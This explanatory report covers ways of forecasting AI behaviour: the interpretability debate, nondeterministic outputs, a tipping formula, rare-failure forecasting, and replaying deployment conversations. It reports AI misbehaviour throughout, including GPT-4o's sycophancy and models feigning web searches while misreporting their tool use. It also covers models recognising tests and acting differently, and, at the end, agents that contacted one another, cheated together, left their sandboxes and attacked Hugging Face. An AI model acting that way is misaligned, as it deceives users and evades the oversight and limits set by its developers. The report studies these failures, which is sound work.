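Amodei made the best-known case for internal measurement in April 2025. He argues that people cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour in AI because they do not understand its internal mechanisms. In this report's terms, that is a problem of limited observation. Developers can test a model by talking to it, but a deceptive model might give reassuring answers. He compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems.

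Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, would reach this point within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. His main evidence was recent progress. Researchers had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But he also believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the researchers may have mapped at most about 3% of those in Sonnet.

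Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on the network that adds by rotating, replied in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025). He accepts that tests of a model's answers have serious flaws, but argues that methods that examine its internals have equally serious ones. Networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap, and the tools for separating them make errors. It is also very hard to prove that a model contains no deception. A researcher who finds no sign of it may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough to rule it out.

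Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles suggest. Nanda also wants more interpretability research, as one of several imperfect safeguards, and he later edited his post to acknowledge that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path. They differ mainly over how reliable interpretability can become. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable", and doesn't expect internal or external methods to meet it for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough. He is less sure what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

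One reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raised a good objection supporting Amodei's view. Companies train their models hard to sound friendly, so a commercial model's answers may be less informative than those of models in academic experiments, and its internals might be a better guide. The model that cheated on coding problems but still scored zero for misalignment is a small example of this.

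Emergent misalignment gives each of them some support. The toxic persona feature responded to bad data before the ordinary test did, as Amodei would hope. But researchers found the feature by studying behaviour that an ordinary test had already revealed, and misalignment may sometimes arise without it. Even a perfect scan would come after training, so it could prevent the release of a dangerous model but not forecast what a dataset will do. That requires a theory of how data change a model. Ye and colleagues list several competing theories for side effects like these, and built their collection partly because there had been too few examples to test those theories.

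Nanda has since become more pessimistic about complete understanding and more interested in simple tools. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field "probably dead". Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had given up on reverse-engineering whole models and would judge its methods by whether they work on practical safety tasks in current models. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become a convert to *probes*, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations. Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples of the property, so they have to know in advance which property to look for.

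## Asking one model the same question many times

Training runs with different seeds produce different models, but even a single finished model can give different answers to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate and comes from sampling. The rest is an unintended effect of rounding in the arithmetic.

A setting called *temperature* controls the deliberate part. The network gives every possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose "tea" has a score of 2, "coffee" has a score of 1 and no other token matters. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "tea" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks "tea" 88% of the time, and at 2 it picks "tea" 62% of the time. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always picking the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

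### Rounding and other people's requests

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, a model often gives different answers to the same question. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. BF16, a number format common in AI, keeps only two or three significant digits, while the older FP32 format keeps about seven.

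A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and because of rounding, a different order of addition slightly changes the scores it gives to possible next tokens. This usually has no visible effect because the top token scores well above the others, but sometimes two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a rounding difference changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter", after which the rest of the answer may also change.

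Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave results identical to the last bit. This is evidence against a popular explanation for the changing order, which is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

The main cause is that servers process requests from several users together, in *batches*. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that it affects how the software splits up long sums. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people sent questions at the same time. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's conclusion that this is the primary reason nearly all language-model services give varying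 results, and that it would also happen on ordinary processors.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported an experiment that removed this cause. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, the researchers first requested 1,000 answers to one prompt from a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different texts. They then replaced the routines for the three operations that involve long sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With the new routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the routines ran somewhat more slowly.

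This is an unusually clean repetition test because all the variation came from one condition, the other traffic on the server. Users could not see that traffic, so to them the variation was as unpredictable as the order of visitors to Music Lab. The engineers made the answer independent of the traffic, which is possible with software but not with the weather, so they did not need to measure or forecast it.

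Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One of the models was a *reasoning model*, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. With BF16 arithmetic, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, varied across the combinations with a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points. With FP32, the variation almost vanished. Nine points is just under three of the AIME's 30 questions, but developers often announce smaller differences as progress.

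Reasoning models varied more than other models, probably because they write longer texts, so there are more points where rounding can change the choice between two nearly tied tokens. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, a 100-token answer has a 1% chance of changing somewhere, while a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has a 63% chance.

Users may also be unable to tell the effects of rounding from a real change in the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* points out that providers may replace a model with a newer version under the same name without telling anyone.

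### Computations without a shortcut

A fixed answer can still be hard to predict if the process that produces it is computationally irreducible, meaning that it has no shortcut. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is reducible, because the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives 500,500 at once. But suppose we start with a whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until we reach 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Nobody knows a formula for the number of steps, though nobody has proved that there isn't one. Similarly, no general shortcut to a language model's answers is known, and it would be very hard to prove that none exists.

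Irreducibility isn't a serious obstacle to predicting how a finished model will answer a particular prompt, because a developer can run a copy on the prompt today, without a shortcut or any understanding of the model. With software like Thinking Machines Lab's, the released copy will give the same answer next month.

She cannot know in advance which prompts the model will receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. In a conversation, each message depends on the earlier answers, and a model that browses the web may read pages that nobody has written yet. Since she can't run every input, she needs a rule that covers the ones she hasn't tried, and irreducibility means that such a rule might not exist. Even then, broad statistics could be predictable, as they may be for the ball in a pinball machine. So irreducibility is a good argument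 against forecasting the exact answer to an unseen prompt, but a weak one against forecasting how often a model makes a given kind of mistake.

### A formula for when answers turn bad

The physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University claim to have found a shortcut for predicting what they call *tipping*, when a model's output starts out acceptable and then becomes false or harmful. The journal *Patterns* published their work in October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

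They compare the model's internal state to a compass needle. To find its direction, they pass six phrases that express a good answer, such as "The Earth is round", through the model and average the resulting activations into an arrow that represents good answers. Six bad phrases give a second arrow in the same way. The *dot product* of two arrows (multiply the matching entries and add the results) is larger if they point in similar directions or if either is longer. On this account, whether the next sentence is good or bad depends on which arrow has the larger dot product with the needle.

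If the prompt gives the needle a larger dot product with the bad arrow than with the good one, the output is bad from the start. Otherwise the model begins with good sentences, and each one is added to its input and pulls the needle towards the good arrow. If the bad arrow is longer and points in a similar direction, a needle that lies along the good arrow can still have a larger dot product with the bad one. In that case, each good sentence moves the needle closer to the point where the output turns bad.

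*Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) illustrates this with two-entry arrows: (0.4, −0.3) for the prompt, (0.8, 0) for good answers and (0.9, 0.5) for bad ones. The prompt's dot product is 0.32 with the good arrow and 0.21 with the bad one, so good leads by 0.11. A good sentence's dot product is 0.64 with the good arrow and 0.72 with the bad one, so bad leads by 0.08. If the prompt and every sentence counted equally, two good sentences would outweigh the prompt and the third sentence would be bad.

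The formula also takes account of how much attention the model pays to each part of the text. For a prompt **A**, a good arrow **B** and a bad arrow **D**, and leaving out a scaling constant, the number of good sentences before the first bad one is

$$n^* = \frac{\mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{B}-\mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{D}}{\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}}\; e^{\mathbf{A}\cdot\mathbf{B}-\mathbf{B}\cdot\mathbf{B}}$$

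rounded up to a whole number. In the example, the fraction is 0.11/0.08, or 1.375, and the exponential is 0.73. The result is just under 1, so the bad sentence comes after one good sentence instead of two, because the model pays more attention to the good sentence than to the prompt.

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) first derived a formula of this kind for a single attention head and checked it by simulating the same head. The two agreed exactly, as the algebra guaranteed, but this is little evidence about real models, which have many heads and layers. The paper's first systematic test on real models used six small ones, with 124 million to 410 million weights, and three questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. Johnson and Huo used the formula to forecast whether tipping would be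 immediate or delayed for each of the 18 combinations of model and question. It was right in 16 cases, compared with 13 for a rule that always forecasts immediate tipping.

This lead of three cases is weak evidence. Even if the cases were independent, a forecaster with the naive rule's success rate of 72% would get at least 16 of 18 right about 9% of the time. They are not independent, since the same three questions recur and some of the models come from the same developer. Many of the confidence intervals for individual cases also included zero, so a different choice of phrases might have reversed those forecasts.

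The way Johnson and Huo scored the forecasts is a bigger problem. In the main comparison, they recorded tipping when the model's internal state came to line up better with the bad arrow, whether or not the text was bad. The forecast of immediate tipping uses the state after one generated token, and according to their description of the method, the observation begins with the same comparison at the same point. The test therefore shows much less than it would if they had compared the forecast with people's judgments of the text.

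In a separate check of the text, Anthropic's Claude sorted 704 generated sentences into good and bad. In 16 of the 18 cases, its labels agreed with the internal measure on whether bad content appeared. (This is not the count of correct forecasts, which was also 16.) But "bad" covered harmful sentences and also off-topic or garbled ones, which models this small readily produce. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so the model represents the two sentences similarly.

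Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, added a model with 12 billion weights and reported 19 correct forecasts out of 21. They compared this with the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, but that standard is too easy if most cases tip immediately. If the original 18 results did not change, the naive rule would have scored between 13 and 16 out of 21.

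They also tested a wider prediction on 207,443 chatbot messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content that was bad predicted whether the next message would be bad much better than the length of the conversation did. This supports the formula only indirectly, because the analysis used labels on the messages and no internal measurements. Some conversations may simply have been about more dangerous subjects throughout.

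In UA.News' *Physicists propose formula to detect undesirable AI responses*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who was not involved in the research, also urges caution, objecting that Johnson and Huo reduced a complex system to one small component, ignored safety training and tested only older models. Johnson replies that advanced systems work on the same mechanical principles. Safety training changes a model's activations, so measuring the arrows in a safety-trained model would capture some of its effect. But Johnson and Huo could not try this on frontier models, whose internals are not public. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* adds that the formula works less well when more than two kinds of answer compete.

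Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, nevertheless conclude that many AI failures are a "foreseeable engineering risk" and not inherently unpredictable. They note that tipping happens even with greedy decoding, so random sampling can't be its general cause. They are right about sampling, but a process without chance can still be unpredictable, as the logistic map is for anyone who knows its starting value only roughly. The formula also requires the actual prompt and a list of bad answers chosen beforehand, and a developer who has both can usually run the model and read its output. The formula could therefore most plausibly serve as a monitor that needs little compute and raises an alarm during a conversation, but someone would need to measure its false alarms on modern models.

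### Bias and variance in a model's mistakes

Asking a model the same question many times also shows what kind of mistakes it makes. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a different problem from one that is right on some attempts and wrong on others. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a formula from statistics:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

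*Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually measure both across repeated training runs, but Hägele and colleagues measure them across repeated answers from one trained model.

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model picks A six times out of ten and B four times. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model's average answer is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). The squared distance between these two is the squared bias, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The squared distance from the model's average is 0.32 for each A answer and 0.72 for each B answer, so the variance is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48. The total error is 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.80, and variance makes up 60% of it.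 Hägele and colleagues call this share *error-incoherence*.

| Answers in ten tries | Error | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A six times, B four times | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

They took at least 30 samples for each question, from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. The main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version above gave similar results.

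More of the error came from variance on questions that led to longer reasoning. Harder questions usually take longer, which alone could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were still clearly more incoherent, though about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, variance tended to make up a larger share of the error as model size increased, though this trend was noisy.

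Hägele and colleagues infer that highly capable AI may cause harm more often through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. This conclusion should be treated with caution. If a model's wrong answers to a question are always the same, the share of its error that comes from variance equals its share of right answers, as the table shows. Improving from never solving a hard question to sometimes solving it therefore makes a model more "incoherent". This may explain part of the trend with model size, but not the difference between longer and shorter reasoning at similar accuracy.

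Longer reasoning may also be a symptom of trouble rather than its cause, since a model that takes a wrong turn early may write more as it tries to recover. Incoherence fell slightly when the researchers gave the models a larger reasoning budget, which suggests that thinking longer isn't harmful in itself. Some of the variance on the science and general-knowledge questions also comes from changes in the input, because each sample had different worked examples in the prompt.

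The conclusion about goals is the least secure. Open-ended safety questions have no agreed right answer from which to measure bias, so the study could measure only how much the answers differed. A model that pursued a single goal by many different routes could still give answers that look scattered. Even if most mistakes are random, a rare consistent one could do more damage.

### One answer or a thousand

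People can know a model's behaviour well even when its answers have high variance. Suppose a model picks among four options completely at random. Its answers have the most variance possible, but someone who has seen a thousand of them knows its behaviour on this question almost perfectly: each option comes up a quarter of the time. If another model always picks B, its answers have no variance, but someone may have no idea what it will choose until she has seen one answer.

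More samples improve a forecast of the distribution of answers. For the model that is right six times out of ten, the margin of error on that rate is about 18 percentage points with 30 samples and about 3 with 1,000. But as with the biased coin, more samples cannot reduce the expected squared error in forecasting whether the next answer will be right below 0.24. That minimum applies only to someone who doesn't control the software. A developer who fixes the sampling seed and the order of addition can run the model once and know the answer exactly.

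*Stochastic CHAOS* argues against making models deterministic, because a single answer hides information contained in the range of possible answers. This seems right for testing. Suppose a developer tries a prompt at temperature 0 and gets a harmless answer. If users run the model at temperature 1, and 5% of the answers they get to the same prompt are harmful, she will probably keep getting harmless answers however often she repeats the test. Removing the randomness makes her result easier to reproduce but less representative of what users will see.

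Repeated sampling also shows the distribution of answers only for the prompt that the developer repeats. UA.News describes an experiment in which GPT-2 gave acceptable answers when a question about vaccines came first in a conversation, and worrying ones when it came last. A thousand samples with the question in one position would give a precise estimate for that position, but the estimate might be badly wrong for the other.

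## Before release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the forecasting of rare outputs

Developers can test only a tiny share of the prompts that users will send, so what they find depends heavily on which ones they choose. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

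### What the tests of GPT-4o missed

OpenAI published two accounts of the failure. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released on 29 April, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback from users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), released three days later, describes the training and testing in more detail.

The update combined several changes involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

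Before the release, OpenAI scored the combined model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

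No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage such behaviour. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update, and later described this as the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

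This failure came from limited observation. Sycophancy was already a known behaviour, and it would have been easy to write questions that invite flattery. OpenAI's testers had also warned of a problem, but the company gave more weight to the A/B tests. Those tests were a poor check for sycophancy because they relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. If users like flattery, a larger A/B test would make the result more precise without making it less misleading.

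The strength of the warning is harder to judge, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they often do, blocking every update that worries them would also block many harmless ones. A test for sycophancy could have resolved the doubt with far less disruption. OpenAI has since said that it will add such tests and block releases over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results look good.

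Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some unknown failures will inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. She proposes using reasoning models to look for them in users' responses.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Users noticed the sycophancy over a weekend because it was common. A much rarer failure might never appear in testing and still happen many times a day after release.

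Suppose a model fails at a rate *p*, and a developer runs *n* independent tests. The chance that she sees no failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. If she sees no failures, she can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With no failures in 10,000 tests, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. She would need 300 million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

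The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what users will do, which a hand-written set of questions is not.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from each test. Normally a test shows only whether the model misbehaved. But because sampling is random, a query that gets a harmless answer today may have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one tomorrow. The researchers call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*, and they use it to forecast failures that have not yet occurred:

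1. Collect a set of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous substance.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*. One way is to ask many times and count the harmful answers. A cheaper way is to choose one harmful text and calculate from the model's token probabilities how likely it is to write exactly that.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest.
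4. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line in step 4 approximately straight.

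In terms of the original probabilities, this means that −ln *p* for the most dangerous query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the tenth most dangerous has a −ln *p* of 8 and the most dangerous has 4. The factor is then one half:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* of the most dangerous | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
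| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | forecast |

A developer who asked each of her 1,000 queries once might well have seen no harmful answer. She would still learn from the forecast that among 100,000 queries there is probably one that gets a harmful answer more than a third of the time.

A harmful answer can also become likely over many queries even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk too. Their forecast, like other forecasts of frequencies, does not identify which answer will be harmful.

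The researchers tested the extreme-value method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, some of which used only 100 test queries, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

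Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific text. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and counted any that contained a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

They also gave a model up to 90,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option under the worst prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test set had pushed the probability above 50%, which is where developers most need a forecast.

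Part of the uncertainty about rare failures comes from limited observation, since finer measurement of the same queries reduces it. But the method assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. In the misuse experiments this was true by design, because another AI model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a new model. Nobody has checked the method at the scale of billions of queries, because that would require generating billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect it to work at that scale, but the forecast extends a line fitted to ten data points, and any error in its slope makes the forecast worse the further the line is extended.

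### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make test queries resemble future ones by using what people have recently asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. They used the share of answers with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate after release.

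OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but they improved their software after the model's release and revised the forecasts accordingly. The forecasts for three of the four models had a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7.

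OpenAI's standard tests, by comparison, use prompts that have caused trouble before. Both methods covered 13 cases in which a problem's rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models. Replaying conversations got the direction of change right in 12 of them, and the standard tests in 7. When smaller changes were included, the gap narrowed, with replaying right in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

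A much simpler method, which assumes that every problem will stay exactly as common as in the previous model, did surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, replay did better than this method on 11 of the 20 problems, but its average score was no better. Replay did better on eight of the 11 problems whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Developers most want to know about these problems, but they can't tell before the release which ones they will be.

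The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, which should have reproduced the rates seen in real use. The replay did not reproduce them for the problems with the largest errors, so something in the simulation differed from the real service. They mainly suspect the software that generated the answers, which they have since changed. They estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Most of the largest errors therefore reflected limited observation rather than unpredictability in the model or its users.

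Calculator hacking also provides some evidence that replay can reveal a behaviour nobody has named. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI learned of it only after release. The researchers later found it by running an automated audit on replayed conversations, so the same audit would have exposed it before release. This evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect. But the audit did not need a grader for calculator hacking, whereas researchers must choose a trait before they can calculate a persona vector.

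The method might also have exposed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy, if the audit had detected it or someone had graded for it. However, the method produces only one new answer per conversation, and OpenAI wrote in its first account of the update that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. In preliminary experiments on the GPT-5 series, simulating several exchanges did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

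Replays can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its replays cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of the riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. That would help with rare failures in familiar kinds of conversation, but not with those that arise because a new model can do something its predecessor could not.

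People outside OpenAI have no access to its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for problems connected with tools and longer tasks than for other problems. OpenAI already had better data that would have reduced the outsiders' error.

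### Two agents that act alike until something changes

All these methods assume that the future resembles the tests. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that without this assumption, even unlimited observation may not be enough to predict an agent's behaviour. They consider an agent that has an internal model of causes and effects and always chooses the action that is best according to this model. The observer sees everything the agent does in one setting, and the outcomes, but not the internal model.

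In their example, two medical AI systems choose between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of the five have good blood pressure. Both systems know from experience that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so both choose treatment 1. Now every patient starts taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The two systems make different predictions about what will happen:

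| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug, both systems | 40% | 60% | 1 |
| After the drug, system A | 20% | 80% | 1 |
| After the drug, system B | 80% | 40% | 0 |

A and B cannot be told apart by their earlier behaviour. They disagree about the three kinds of patient who used to have poor blood pressure. A's model implies that once these patients' blood pressure improves, treatment 0 will fail for all three kinds and treatment 1 will work for two. B's model implies that treatment 0 will work for all three and treatment 1 for none. No patient in the original setting could have shown which model is right, so records of a million more such patients would not help an observer predict the choice.

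The records do narrow the possibilities. For the two kinds of patient whose blood pressure was already good, the drug changes nothing. Treatment 1 works for both and treatment 0 for only one, which gives treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points across all patients. The other three kinds make up 60% of patients and could raise or lower this lead by up to 60 points. The lead could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 points, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

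She could if the new situation were more familiar. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 worked for 80% and treatment 0 for 20%. Those patients would give treatment 1 a known lead of 54 points (0.9 × 60), and the remaining 10% could change it by at most 10 points, so any agent that had learned the original setting correctly would choose treatment 1.

The agent can also be predictable if the observer has seen it perform competently in several settings, especially ones that already included part of the change, or if she knows something about the causes involved that the agent also knows. If no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery in the original example, the patients who already had good blood pressure would show what to expect for everyone else. Treatment 1 worked for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half, so the agent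 would choose treatment 1.

Weaker assumptions make prediction harder. Bellot and colleagues prove that the agent's earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any choice if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how. The same is true if the agent pursues a goal of its own and nobody knows how that goal relates to the outcome being measured.

The theorem covers only one kind of data, so it does not establish inherent unpredictability. A different measurement could remove the uncertainty, as with the hidden switch in Young's proof. Someone who could read the internal models would see the difference between A and B. A developer could also simulate the new drug, if she thought of it, and watch what each system does. Language models may not have consistent internal models or always choose the best option, so the exact bounds may not apply to them. The underlying problem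 probably does apply, since several explanations can fit a language model's behaviour in one setting but imply different behaviour in others.

### When the model can recognise the test

A model may also behave differently after release if it notices that it is no longer being tested. Models have become increasingly good at telling when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test or from real use. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. They relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

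This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves differently during tests. It does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour after release, because recognising a test may change how the model behaves.

Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

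Realistic tests are harder to make for an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and using the internet. One task can involve hundreds of such actions, and each depends on the state of other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model, the judge, was given a real continuation of a session and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code, past responses and read-only network services. However, the judge was GPT-5.4, and a more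 capable model might still detect the difference.

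## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Tests of AI agents usually record one agent working alone on one task. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of such tests at once when many of the agents found a way to contact one another, began to cheat together, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report that August, OpenAI called the intrusion the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

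### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a *flag*. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, an environment intended to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents.

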